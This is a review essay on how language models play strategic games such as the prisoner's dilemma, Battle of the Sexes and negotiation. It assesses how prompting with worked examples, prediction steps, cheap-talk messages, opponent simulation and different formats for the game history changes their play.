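In the literature surveyed by van Duijn and colleagues, language models generally cooperate more than self-interest predicts and do poorly in games where players have to coordinate. Most of the evidence comes from older models that answered a scripted prompt without extended reasoning.

The evidence on cooperation comes mainly from the prisoner's dilemma. In 100-round games, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do and were quick to forgive. But Llama 3 exploited any opponent who didn't always cooperate, and GPT-4 never forgave a single defection. Cooperation looks weaker still in newer models. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models in high-stakes scenarios and found that both players cooperated in only 47% of its prisoner's dilemmas. If the two chose independently, each cooperated about 69% of the time, still well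 above the zero expected of self-interested players in a single round.

In Vidler and Walsh's version of the game, mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points, mutual defection earned each 1, and a lone defector earned 10. Two copies of GPT-4o mini cooperated in all 100 rounds. When the researchers added a sentence stating that the Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, both copies defected in 99 of 100 rounds, and each earned about 100 points instead of 300. Agreeableness from post-training is an obvious possible explanation for the original cooperation, but a firm preference for being nice wouldn't vanish so easily. The model may instead have treated the added sentence as a hint about the expected answer, which would be agreeableness toward the person who wrote the prompt. Each round's prompt also contained all earlier rounds, so the 99 rounds of mutual defection may reflect one early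 choice that the copies kept repeating.

Even the fully cooperative pair missed a better arrangement. If they had taken turns defecting, each would have alternated between 10 and 0, averaging 5 a round instead of 3. Taking turns requires coordination, which van Duijn and colleagues see as the second weakness. People who play Battle of the Sexes repeatedly often alternate between the two options, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, although Akata and colleagues found that it could predict a partner who alternated. Riemer and colleagues measured the same gap between prediction and action. GPT-4's choices are hard to explain by agreeableness, since an agreeable player would sometimes choose its partner's favourite.

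Single-round results need more careful interpretation. In *GT-HarmBench*, the two players made the same choice in 47% of Battle of the Sexes games. Tossing coins would give 50%, but players without communication or history may have no better method, so the low score is partly due to the game itself.

Models coordinate well in some games. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had copies of the same model play single-round games without communicating. In most types of two-player game, all the commercially hosted models and several open-weight ones did better than the Nash equilibrium predicts. The open-weight models failed in Battle of the Sexes and in games where the players must choose differently. Most models did poorly in teams once there were three possible actions.

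A shared bias would produce some of this pattern. If each copy picks the first option 90% of the time, the two match in 82% of games and differ in only 18%, compared with 50% each for coin tosses. The same bias that hurts a model at rock-paper-scissors would look like skill when the task is to match. *GT-HarmBench* supports this explanation, since models in its simple coordination games mostly picked whichever option the prompt listed first.

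### Pretraining, post-training or no room to reason

Base models provide the best evidence on whether pretraining causes these weaknesses. Sobotka and colleagues repeated their belief experiments on the base versions of Qwen3 8B and 14B. In most cases the probes were again more accurate than the models' stated beliefs, and accuracy again fell as the inference needed more steps. So post-training didn't create these weaknesses. But the researchers did not compare beliefs with actions in base models, so the results don't show where the belief-action gap comes from.

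Riemer and colleagues' Llama-2 results partly fill that gap. The base models predicted their partner almost perfectly but played as if they had no partner, as one would expect if pretraining teaches prediction but not how to act on it. The chat versions predicted slightly less well and had somewhat lower regret, so post-training, if anything, helped, though the difference in regret was within the margin of error. But poor play by a base model doesn't prove that it lacks the ability to play well, because a base model isn't trained to win, and the most natural continuation of a game record may be another mediocre move.

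Model size explains little within the range tested. Riemer and colleagues thought that the bigger Llama-2 models played better, but the 7B and 70B base versions had the same regret. Sobotka and colleagues found that Qwen3 32B had the best beliefs on average, but whether the 8B or 14B version did better depended on the task. Size didn't predict success in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* either.

The answer format matters more. Sobotka and colleagues' prompts told the model to reply with only the letter of its action, leaving no room to write out a calculation. When they gave the matrix games to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, the letter bias mostly disappeared and beliefs drifted more slowly. Both models also identified the opponent's type better in the two-step version than in the one-step version. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning, had the same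 trouble with the two-step version as the open-weight models and was biased toward the letter B. It acted on its stated beliefs fairly well when there were two actions. Best-responding to those beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games, compared with 28.1% of three-action games.

Riemer and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Against partners who repeated one move in rock-paper-scissors, its regret was 0.07, slightly better than the counting program's, even though it predicted only 64% of those moves when asked. It therefore played better than its own predictions would have allowed. When the partner's move depended on earlier moves, in the style of tit-for-tat, its regret rose to 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the program. With such a partner in the prisoner's dilemma, its regret was 4.79, compared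 with 0.25 for the program. But it beat the program against the same kind of partner in Battle of the Sexes.

Models that reason more sometimes do worse. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a word-guessing game, Decrypto, in which reasoning models did worse than older models without reasoning, and theory-of-mind tests in which accuracy fell as the reasoning got longer. Reasoning models differ from the others in both training and answer format, so we can't tell from these comparisons which one caused the difference.

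None of these experiments directly tests whether a lack of interactive experience caused the failures, because none trains the same model with and without it. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training used tasks with checkable answers, so its success against fixed partners suggests that a model can learn to exploit a simple habit without training against opponents. Missing experience is a more plausible cause of its failures against partners who react. Riemer and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning on these small games would easily fix the play they observed, but they argue that developers don't retrain a model for each new partner, so a deployed model still has to adapt from the record in its prompt.

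## How much strategic behaviour can a better prompt recover?

Without retraining a model, developers can add solved examples to its prompt, ask it for a forecast before it moves, or pass on a message from the other player. None of this gives the model experience of play, so if its choices improve, either the prompt supplied a missing step or the model already had the ability and wasn't using it.

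### Worked examples of strategic reasoning

Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023), in *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, wrote a program that turns a small game into a worked example for the prompt. Each example searches through the possible outcomes, works out what they are worth to each player and, if something is hidden, forms a belief about it. One of them, shortened and reworded, goes like this:

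> Gopher can play a1 or a2, and Bob can play b1 or b2. With a1 and b1, Gopher gets 8 and Bob gets 7. With a1 and b2, they get 6 and 5. With a2 and b1, they get 4 and 3. With a2 and b2, they get 2 and 1. Each wants as much as possible. What is Gopher's best action? If Bob plays b1, he gets 7 or 3, which averages 5. If he plays b2, he gets 5 or 1, which averages 3. So Bob will choose b1. Against b1, Gopher gets 8 from a1 and 4 from a2, so Gopher should play a1.

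A new game follows the examples, and a model that predicts text well will tend to continue in the same way, with the new payoffs in place of the old ones. The example treats Bob as naive, the kind of opponent the instructions told the model to expect. He averages over Gopher's two actions without considering which one Gopher will choose.

The main model was OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a base model trained on text and code. Its prompt contained two solved games, and it then had to find the best response in games with new payoffs, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes. The players moved at the same time in some games, took turns in others, and did both in the two-stage games.

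| Prompt | Simultaneous games (35) | Turn-taking games (35) | Two-stage games (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New game only | 29% | 60% | 30% |
| New game and "think step by step" | 49% | 54% | 37% |
| Two solved games, answers only | 37% | 71% | 27% |
| Two solved games with reasoning | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Examples that gave only the answers helped little, so most of the improvement came from the reasoning. In the simultaneous games, removing the search steps from the reasoning lowered accuracy to 66%, and removing the steps about values lowered it to 88%.

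The model also did well on games unlike its examples. It chose correctly in 28 of 30 games with three or four actions and in all 15 games with three players. Both examples showed self-interested players, but when the instructions changed the goal to helping the other player, the model got all 35 games right, compared with one when it had no examples. In another set of games, the model had to use the opponent's move to infer a fact that only the opponent could see. It succeeded in 14 of 15 games when its examples included reasoning about beliefs and in 7 of 15 when they didn't.

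The researchers then had the model bargain with 11 people over hats, books and balls, without either side knowing what the items were worth to the other. With annotated examples from a human negotiator, the model earned 7.6 points per game. It earned 6.7 when the examples left out the reasoning about the other side's preferences, and 4.8 when they left out all reasoning. The people didn't earn less as a result.

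Because code-davinci-002 had no instruction tuning, its results suggest that a model can learn the parts of strategic reasoning from pretraining without learning to combine them unprompted. The scores are now out of date, and the tests were small. A much weaker model, text-curie-001, got 27 of the 35 simultaneous games right whether or not its examples included reasoning, so a simple rule is probably enough to get many of these games right.

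### Predicting before choosing

A much shorter addition to the prompt can also help. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten-round games among GPT-4, four other models of its period and some simple programs. GPT-4 had the highest overall score, and in games of the prisoner's dilemma type it earned 87% of the maximum possible.

GPT-4 did well in the prisoner's dilemma because it refused to forgive a defection. In this version, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets nothing. One program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the rest, scoring 90 points. It would have scored 72 if it had forgiven the program at once. But against a program that always cooperated,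 GPT-4 also cooperated and scored 80, when defecting every time would have scored 100.

When researchers told GPT-4 in the prompt that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again after a defection. This is an improvement if play is judged by the pair's combined score, which can reach 154 points instead of 100, but not if it is judged by GPT-4's own score, which falls.

GPT-4 failed more clearly in Battle of the Sexes. When both players make the same choice, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. When they choose differently, both get nothing. Against a program that alternated between the options, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite and earned 50 points, while following the alternation would have earned 85. Yet it could predict the program's moves from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when the prompt described a game between two other players.

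The researchers therefore asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 then began to alternate in round 5 and matched the program in 80% of rounds instead of 50%. They also had 195 people play both games against GPT-4. In Battle of the Sexes, people whose opponent predicted first earned about 0.7 points more per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, their scores didn't change measurably, though the two sides cooperated slightly more often.

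GPT-4 didn't change its play in the last round, or when Akata and colleagues varied the chance that the game would continue. They suggest that next-token training leads a model to focus on the immediate context. That is plausible, but GPT-4's post-training could also be responsible.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models against a tougher opponent. The models played 150 rounds as an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk. The employer, who chooses whether to inspect, was a program that adapted to the employee's expectations.

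| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |

With the added step, GPT-4.1 did about as well as the 67 human players. So did GPT-5, which reasons before answering anyway and earned 26.6 with the ordinary prompt.

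The last column casts doubt on the idea that the prompt works by getting a model to act on a good forecast. Gemini's payoff rose by more than half even though its forecasts were worse than guessing. Payoffs may have risen because forecasting led the models to vary their choices, which makes a player harder to exploit. Across the eight groups of players, including the humans, those who switched actions more often earned more.

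Sohail and colleagues also describe the added step in two ways. In one, the model predicts and then chooses. In the other, the prediction was "used to select the corresponding rational choice", which could mean that software made the choice. If so, some of the gain came from outside the model.

### A message before each move

Players can also send each other messages. Economists call these messages cheap talk if they don't directly affect payoffs or commit anyone to anything. Cheap talk can help when players want the same outcome but don't know what the others will do, though listeners have less reason to believe it when interests conflict.

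Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested one-word messages in a four-player Stag Hunt. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare instead, the hare hunters get 3 each and the stag hunters get nothing. In groups of four different models, messages raised the rate of stag hunting from zero to 48.3%, and in cooperative rounds the word was usually "stag".

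That rate alone doesn't show that the players did better. Hunting the stag is the better choice only if the chance that all three others will do the same is at least 30%. If each player independently hunted the stag 48.3% of the time, that chance would be only 11%, and everyone would be better off hunting hares. The messages helped only if they led the players to hunt the stag in the same rounds.

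In groups of two pairs of related models, the rate was about 50% with or without messages, but the average payoff rose from 17.9 to 30.0, with no variation between games. These figures are inconsistent, because a player can reach 30 points over the pilot study's three rounds only if everyone hunts the stag every time.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 19,200 ten-round matches among four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In half of the matches, the players sent each other a one-sentence message before every move. Players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

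The players without messages weren't simply acting at random, which would produce a switching rate of 50%. Two of the models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3, switched more than 90% of the time, and most of their players alternated from start to finish. They did this even in Harmony, a game where action A is better whatever the other player does. In most of the alternating pairs, both players chose A in one round and both chose B in the next. In Harmony, this earned them 5 points each in one round and nothing in the next, when they could have had 5 every time.

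Messages reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, and increased it in five, all of which used a story about social or team interaction. To test whether the content mattered, the researchers replaced the latest message with unrelated text, left the rest of the prompt unchanged and recalculated the model's probabilities. For Qwen, the real message cut expected switching by 12.9 percentage points, while the unrelated text cut it by 7.4. For Falcon 3, the two effects were about equal. Some of the benefit may therefore come from putting any new text between the model's last move and its next one, which could interrupt a pattern the model would otherwise continue. But labelling the unrelated text as the partner's message increased switching in all four models.

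### Is steadier play better play?

Lorè and colleagues' measure of stability doesn't depend on which action a player sticks to, so one who defects in every round counts as perfectly stable. With their payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate in one round and both defect in the next average 2 points each a round, compared with 3 if they always cooperate and 1 if they always defect.

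In these experiments, stability and payoffs rose together. Messages increased the share of rounds in which both players chose A by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game, and average payoffs by 0.4 to 1.0 points a round. But payoffs may have risen because the messages encouraged players to choose A, with stability as a by-product.

*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026), an earlier study of the prisoner's dilemma, argues that stability is worth having even if the players settle on a poor outcome, because people can correct a system that behaves consistently. An operator might well want consistency, but so would an opponent looking for a pattern to exploit. In Sohail and colleagues' game, where the employer was such an opponent, more switching was associated with higher payoffs. Lore and Heydari also found that, in some networks of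 50 players, one-word messages made the average level of cooperation more erratic than it was with no messages.

More cooperation can also come with lower average payoffs. In Madmoun and Lahlou's public goods game, four players put tokens into a pot, the pot grows by 60%, and the players share it equally. They can then pay to punish each other. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184 to 128 tokens. Contributions always increase the group's total, so the loss must have come from punishment, which costs the punisher one token and the target three.

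When the pot quadrupled instead, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100% and payoffs from 458 to 480. This is a much easier problem because four players splitting a fourfold pot each get back their own contribution in full.

### The same payoffs in different words

If adding a sentence to a prompt can improve play, an irrelevant change of wording might also make it worse. Language models often play differently when the story around a game changes, although in game theory the story makes no difference as long as the payoffs stay the same. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that a story about sharing among friends raises cooperation by 31 percentage points compared with a story about business. The estimate covers three models and four games, but it uses rates reconstructed from earlier publications, with the effects scaled down by 30% as a precaution.

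*GT-HarmBench* added explicit numerical payoffs to realistic scenarios and found that models chose the Nash equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often and the best outcome for the group 10.6 points less often. When it removed the story and left only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas.

Some of this sensitivity is reasonable. Friends usually care about each other's payoffs, so a reader might infer from a story about friends that the listed points aren't all that matters. It is harder to justify a model cooperating less just because the prompt is in another language. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that English prompts led to more cooperation than Vietnamese ones in every model tested, by up to 29 percentage points. Direct instructions about character changed behaviour less reliably. Claude, for example, remained cooperative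 even when prompted to be selfish.

There is less evidence that wording changes how well a model reasons about its opponent. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compares three descriptions of a bluffing game and reports that changing the wording had the largest effect of any of its robustness checks. But each model played only ten games per description. Also, only one description used the word "bluff" and gave an example of bluffing, so it gave the model a hint about how to play as well as different wording.

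The failure to act on beliefs seems harder to fix. GPT-4 still didn't alternate in Battle of the Sexes when Akata and colleagues changed the order or labels of the options, the currency, the story or the payoffs. Sobotka and colleagues recast their matrix games as financial decisions by a chief executive and found the same broad pattern of failures. On this evidence, rewording a game is more likely to change a model's goal than to make the model act on its beliefs about the other player.

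### When more information makes play worse

A longer record of the interaction should help a player understand a partner. *Do You Get the Hint?* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2025) tested this with Concept, a board game in which one player picks clues from a fixed list and the others guess the answer. For the Eiffel Tower, the clues might be a building, metal, and a flag in blue, white and red. The researchers gave seven models the clues from 1,103 English rounds that people had played online.

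One prompt showed the final clues and allowed ten guesses. The other followed the original round step by step, adding and removing clues as the clue-giver had and listing the people's wrong guesses, so it showed how the clue-giver had responded to misunderstandings. All seven models did worse with this more detailed prompt. Llama 3.3's success rate fell from 35% to 25% and DeepSeek-V3's from 35% to 31%, while people found the answer 92% of the time.

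With both prompts, models often repeated a wrong guess that the prompt had already listed. Gevers and Daelemans conclude that models struggle to infer the clue-giver's intentions and to give up a first interpretation. That may be right, but the comparison also changed other things. The step-by-step prompt tied the number of guesses to how many the people had made, which was often fewer than ten, and the models had to make some of those guesses from incomplete clues. Six of the seven models could output only ten tokens, too few to write out any reasoning. The clue-giver was also responding to other people's mistakes rather than the model's.

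Advice can also lower players' earnings. Madmoun and Lahlou had players play a series of shorter games before the public goods game with punishment. After each one, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a brief strategic lesson, which the researchers added to the next prompt. Players given these lessons earned an average of 154 tokens in the final game, 27% less than players who started without any preparation. Players who went through the same series of games but received generic advice, such as to consider the options carefully, earned 251.

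The harmful lessons were partly true. Some came from three-round prisoner's dilemmas, where defecting early is often sensible, but the players applied them to a longer game in which cooperation could be worthwhile. Of the reasoning samples that players wrote before their moves, 62% showed this pessimism about cooperation, compared with less than 5% among players given the bland advice. A model with a lesson in its prompt may not be able to tell when the lesson applies.

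### What the prompt leaves to the model

Asking a model to predict the other player's move works best when the model can already predict it correctly but doesn't use the prediction to choose its own move. GPT-4 had this problem when it failed to alternate in Battle of the Sexes, where the right reply is to copy the predicted move. In rock-paper-scissors, the player must also work out which move beats the predicted one, and Riemer and colleagues found that Mixtral still played badly with a mostly correct prediction in its prompt. Gandhi and colleagues included this step in their prompt's examples. They show that a prompt can correct a poor reply when the payoffs are known and the calculation is short enough for the model to copy.

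Correct reasoning doesn't help much if it starts from a wrong belief about the opponent. Gandhi and colleagues tested this with an opponent that expected the model to reason about it and prepared a reply. When the prompt's examples were written for a naive opponent, the model chose correctly in 28 of 35 games. When they covered the cleverer opponent, it chose correctly in 34 or 35, depending on whether it reasoned in one call or several. The researchers could choose suitable examples because they knew which opponent the model faced, but in most real encounters the player has to find that out.

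A good prompt can fail when both players use it. Suppose both players in Battle of the Sexes follow the worked example with Gopher and Bob. Each assumes that the other is naive and will choose their own favourite, since it averages 5 points and the alternative averages 3.5. Each therefore picks the other's favourite. Their choices differ, so both get nothing, although neither made an arithmetic mistake.

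In a repeated game, a correct prediction of the next move can still lead to a poor reply. Akata and colleagues' prompt has the model predict only the next move, so by Kang's argument even accurate predictions generally can't sustain cooperation that depends on later rounds. However, GPT-4 and the people it played did cooperate slightly more often when it predicted first, so it can't always have chosen the best reply for the single round. A better prompt would have the model predict how its partner will react to each possible move. For that, the model needs either a record in which somebody has tried those moves or sound expectations from its training.

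## Does it help to frame the prompt around a learning algorithm?

Since the 1950s, game theorists have had procedures for learning from an opponent's past moves. Algorithmic framing builds a prompt, or a series of prompts, around the steps of such a procedure. The procedure determines what to work out and in what order, and the model carries out the steps that need language or judgement, such as guessing how an irritated buyer will respond to a high offer.

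### Three rounds of fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, the player counts how often the opponent has made each move and takes those frequencies as its belief. It then plays the best response to that belief.

Suppose a seller whose item cost 43 can ask for 60 or 50, while the buyer decides at the same time whether to be firm or flexible. A flexible buyer pays either price, and a firm one pays 50 but not 60. Asking for 60 therefore earns 17 or nothing, and asking for 50 always earns 7.

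| Round | Flexible so far | Expected profit from 60 | Expected profit from 50 | Seller asks | Buyer is | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no record | unknown | 7 | 50 | flexible | 7 |
| 2 | 1 of 1 | 17 | 7 | 60 | firm | 0 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 8.5 | 7 | 60 | firm | 0 |

The buyer has now been flexible in one round out of three, so asking for 60 has an expected profit of only 5.7. The seller therefore asks for 50 in round 4. A seller who responded only to the buyer's latest move would have switched to 50 a round earlier, but would also go back to 60 after a single flexible reply.

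Smoothed fictitious play makes the seller less predictable by adding a random number to each expected profit before comparing them. If we divide the profits by 20, so that they lie between 0 and 1, and draw the random numbers from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√t in round t, the seller asks for 60 in round 3 with probability 0.54. If the buyer continued to be flexible half the time, that probability would rise to 0.70 by round 100 and almost 1 by round 10,000.

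### A simulated buyer

*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts this procedure to language models that negotiate in ordinary sentences. In the first game, a seller has an item that cost 43 and a buyer can spend up to 63, but each knows only their own figure. They exchange offers and messages for up to ten turns. In the second game, each player holds 25 units of one resource, which they value at 0.5 per unit, and 5 units of another, which they value at 2.5 per unit. The partner's holdings and values are reversed, so if they swap all their lower-value units, each gains 50. The same two players meet repeatedly.

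The researchers first checked whether adapting was necessary. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash seven prompts, including ones to beg, insult the other side or play tit-for-tat, and no prompt was best against all the others. When pairs of copies of the model negotiated 20 times with the full record in view, most copies earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five. The paper also proves that no fixed strategy is best against every opponent, but the seven-prompt experiment is the better argument, because the proof uses an opponent who agrees to a deal only if the player's message is the one the player was least likely to write.

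Negotiators rarely repeat a sentence exactly, so counting moves doesn't work here. A second language model reads the earlier negotiations, summarises the opponent's habits and then replies as the opponent would. Its prompt includes an instruction to assume the reply that is best for the player when it is unsure, which encourages exploration. For example, if a seller has never asked for 60, there is no record of how the buyer would respond. The simulated buyer therefore accepts, the seller tries 60 in a real negotiation, and the real buyer's response goes into the record.

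The best response is just as hard to calculate, since nobody can list every possible message. Instead, the player's model generates five strategies and writes a message for each. A program then plays out the rest of the negotiation for each message, with the player's model on one side and the simulated buyer on the other, and sends the message that led to the highest simulated profit. This process repeats after each reply from the real buyer.

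### What the simulation gained, and what it cost

Liu, Wang and colleagues compared this method with several others that also leave the model's weights unchanged. One let the model reason at length before answering. Another generated several messages and had a model pick the best one without simulation. A third asked the model to do the whole routine, including the simulation, in a single answer. The table shows the gain over the plain model in the buyer–seller game, against an opponent run by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

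| Player | Long reasoning | Judge picks a message | Simulation in one answer | Separate simulated opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +2.0 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | −1.5 | +2.1 | +1.4 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3, buyer | −0.4 | +4.1 | +2.6 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | +11.2 | +18.1 | +11.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | not tested | −1.8 | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | not tested | +10.6 | +5.3 | +14.7 |

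The paper doesn't give a unit for these gains. Only 20 points of profit are at stake in each negotiation, so the gains are probably percentage points of that total.

Across both roles in both games, opponent simulation had the highest average in 11 of the 12 cases, but its lead was often small. For Claude, the lead was within the margin of error, and as a seller, Qwen did almost as well when a judge picked the message. The clearest gains over the judge were for Qwen and Llama as buyers. The method also beat opponents that used other techniques for learning between negotiations, such as advice from a critic. All of these opponents were language models, so it is uncertain how well the simulation would imitate a person.

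Much of the benefit came from having different strategies to choose between. When the researchers sampled five messages without first asking for five strategies, Qwen's gain as a buyer fell from 10.0 to 1.6, and Llama's gain as a seller fell from 14.7 to slightly below zero. Simulating a buyer isn't much use if all five messages make nearly the same offer. Fictitious play has no step for coming up with different approaches, because in a small game the rules already list the moves.

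With Gemini as the player, the method used about 6 times as many tokens as the plain model with two candidate messages, 11 times as many with four and 29 times as many with ten. The gains were 4.3, 12.1 and 12.7, so going beyond four candidates added very little. Llama kept improving beyond four candidates, and its gain rose from 8.8 with four to 14.1 with eight, which took 11 times as many tokens as the plain model. The simulations can run at the same time, so the delay grows much less than the token count. But the paper gives token counts only for its own method, so it is hard to say how much of the lead over the judge came from using more tokens.

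### How to write down the history

Any such procedure needs a record of earlier rounds in the prompt, and the format of that record can change how a model plays. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) tested this in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* with 18 copies of GPT-4o, which chose driving routes for 40 rounds. The first road network has two routes. From 400 points, each driver pays 210 plus 10 for every driver on the chosen route. In equilibrium, nine drivers take each route and everyone keeps 100 points.

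The second network adds a free bridge between the two routes. A driver keeps more by crossing it, whatever the others do, so in equilibrium all 18 cross. This crowds the roads at both ends, and each driver keeps only 40. The effect is known as Braess's paradox.

The researchers wrote the history in eight ways. Players saw either the full transcript, including their own earlier answers, or a short summary of each round. The history gave either their payoffs or their regrets, and either only their own choices or everyone's. Regret here compares a player's choice with the best route in that single round. The table shows the average number of drivers, out of 18, who crossed the bridge.

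| Record of earlier rounds | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs, own choices only | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regrets, everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regrets, own choices only | 17.5 | 17.7 |

If drivers chose at random, 6 would cross the bridge, more than the 4.7 who crossed when players had the most detailed record. Human players in an earlier experiment averaged 14.8.

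In the first network, summaries made the biggest difference. With full transcripts, drivers tended to leave a crowded route at once and crowd the other one, so the quieter route had only about 15% of them in an average round. With summaries it had about 40%, close to the ideal 50%, and average regret was four to five times lower. Players with summaries also switched routes less. In both networks, players who saw only their own choices switched less too. Reporting regrets instead of payoffs had no consistent effect in the first network, where neither route is better in equilibrium.

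In their written reasoning, models given full transcripts often considered only the latest round. Some predicted that the other players would leave a crowded route, and then followed them to the new one. Goodyear and colleagues describe these observations as anecdotal.

A record of regrets also contains the result of a calculation, because the software has already worked out what a driver would have kept on the other road. If 17 drivers share a route, each keeps 20 points. One who had switched would have kept 170, so the prompt reports a regret of 150. The regret for taking the bridge is always zero, so a player who keeps choosing the option with zeros beside it will look strategically competent. Equilibrium is also not a good outcome in the second network, since all 18 drivers would each keep 100 points instead of 40 if they ignored the bridge and split evenly.

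GPT-4o players given summaries of their own choices and regrets came closer to equilibrium in the second network than two standard learning algorithms, one of them a relative of Hedge. But the prompt also gave the models the cost of every road, while the algorithms had only the payoffs from 40 rounds to learn from.

A summary can also remove information a player needs. On one of the loss sequences that Park and colleagues used to test regret, GPT-4 did better than the standard low-regret algorithms when it had the full record, but much worse with a summary. Their summaries listed totals, which leave out the order of the moves, and order matters most against an opponent who alternates or copies the last move.

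### Following the steps or only naming them

Problems without an opponent show more clearly how much of an algorithm a model carries out. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a choice of five buttons. One button gave a point 60% of the time and the others 40%, and the model had to find the best one by trying them. In more than 60% of runs with the basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early in the game and never tried it again.

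The only combination of model and prompt that explored reliably was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a list of how often it had pressed each button and the average reward, and a reminder to reason step by step. When the researchers replaced the list with the full record, the share of runs in which GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of the game rose from 3% to 12%. But its median reward over those 200 rounds was higher with the full record, because exploring lowers the reward early and raises it later.

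Those models date from 2023. Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLVE*, went further with Gemini 1.5 and the small Gemma models, which are also long out of date. They used the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. It takes each option's average reward, adds a bonus that is larger for options the player has seldom tried, and picks the option with the highest total. They calculated the averages and bonuses and put them in the prompt, so the model only had to add each pair of numbers and choose the largest total.

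Each method's score is how often its reward was significantly higher than another method's. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 60% with the algorithm's intermediate results, the same as with a plain summary, while UCB itself scored 91%. The two Gemma models did worse with the intermediate results than with the raw record. A model gains most from these results when it couldn't have worked them out alone. In a harder task, recommending films to users with different tastes, they raised Pro's score from 7% to 64%.

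*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) shows a model failing to follow an algorithm it could describe. Told to act as the UCB algorithm, Gemma 2 27B wrote out the formula and correctly assigned an infinite value to the buttons it had never tried. It then chose a button it had already tried, on the grounds that that button's value was "high enough to warrant another try".

In opponent simulation, by contrast, a program compares the simulated profits and sends the message with the highest one, so the model can't work through the routine and then ignore the result. Nothing prevents this when the model does the whole routine in a single answer, and for Claude, Qwen and Llama that version usually gained less. With Gemini as the player, the difference depended on the role. Against opponents run by Claude, Qwen and Llama, the single answer gained the buyer 5.5, 2.2 and 5.4 points, compared with 6.9, 5.4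 and 5.6 for the separate simulation. For the seller, the gains were 1.0, 2.6 and 2.5, compared with 4.9, 4.1 and 5.2. The margins of error are wide, but a capable model can apparently do a good part of the routine on its own.

### Does the guarantee survive?

Smoothed fictitious play is attractive partly because it comes with a guarantee on regret. Liu, Wang and colleagues restate the known result that if the random numbers are normally distributed and shrink in proportion to 1/√t, the total expected regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, whatever the opponent does.

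The result assumes that the player counts the opponent's moves exactly and finds the exact best response to those counts. The negotiation system instead relies on a language model's impression of the opponent and picks the best of five messages. It also leaves out the added noise, because the researchers found that the messages and simulations already vary enough. But nothing ensures that this variation shrinks at the rate the proof needs, or stays large enough to protect the player from an opponent who has worked out the method. The theory is a good reason to build the system this way, but it gives no bound on the system's regret.

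A second theorem bounds the effect of errors in the simulated opponent. Suppose that at each of the opponent's turns, the simulated and real probabilities of any reply differ by at most ε. Then the predicted value of a strategy, on a scale from 0 to 1, is wrong by at most the sum of these errors over the opponent's remaining turns. This bound is correct, but the paper also claims that a player who plans perfectly against the simulated opponent loses at most the same sum, and the correct bound on that loss is twice as large.

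A one-turn example shows that the theorem's limit on the player's loss is too low. Suppose a deal is worth 1 and no deal is worth 0. The real buyer accepts message A with probability 0.50 and message B with probability 0.68. The simulated buyer is off by 0.10 on each, accepting A with probability 0.60 and B with probability 0.58. The player therefore sends A and has an expected loss of 0.18, although the theorem allows only 0.10. The correct limit is 0.20, because the simulation can overestimate the chance of acceptance for one message and underestimate it for the other. In a ten-turn negotiation the opponent has five turns, so an error of 0.10 at each allows a loss of up to 1, the full value of the deal, and the limit guarantees nothing. The instruction to be optimistic increases the error by design.

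The regret result also has the limitation that tit-for-tat exposed, since it holds the opponent's other moves fixed. Within one negotiation, the simulated buyer reacts to what the seller says, which a forecast of the next move does not capture. Between negotiations, however, the theory treats the opponent's average behaviour as fixed, so it does not cover a buyer who retaliates next week for a hard bargain today.

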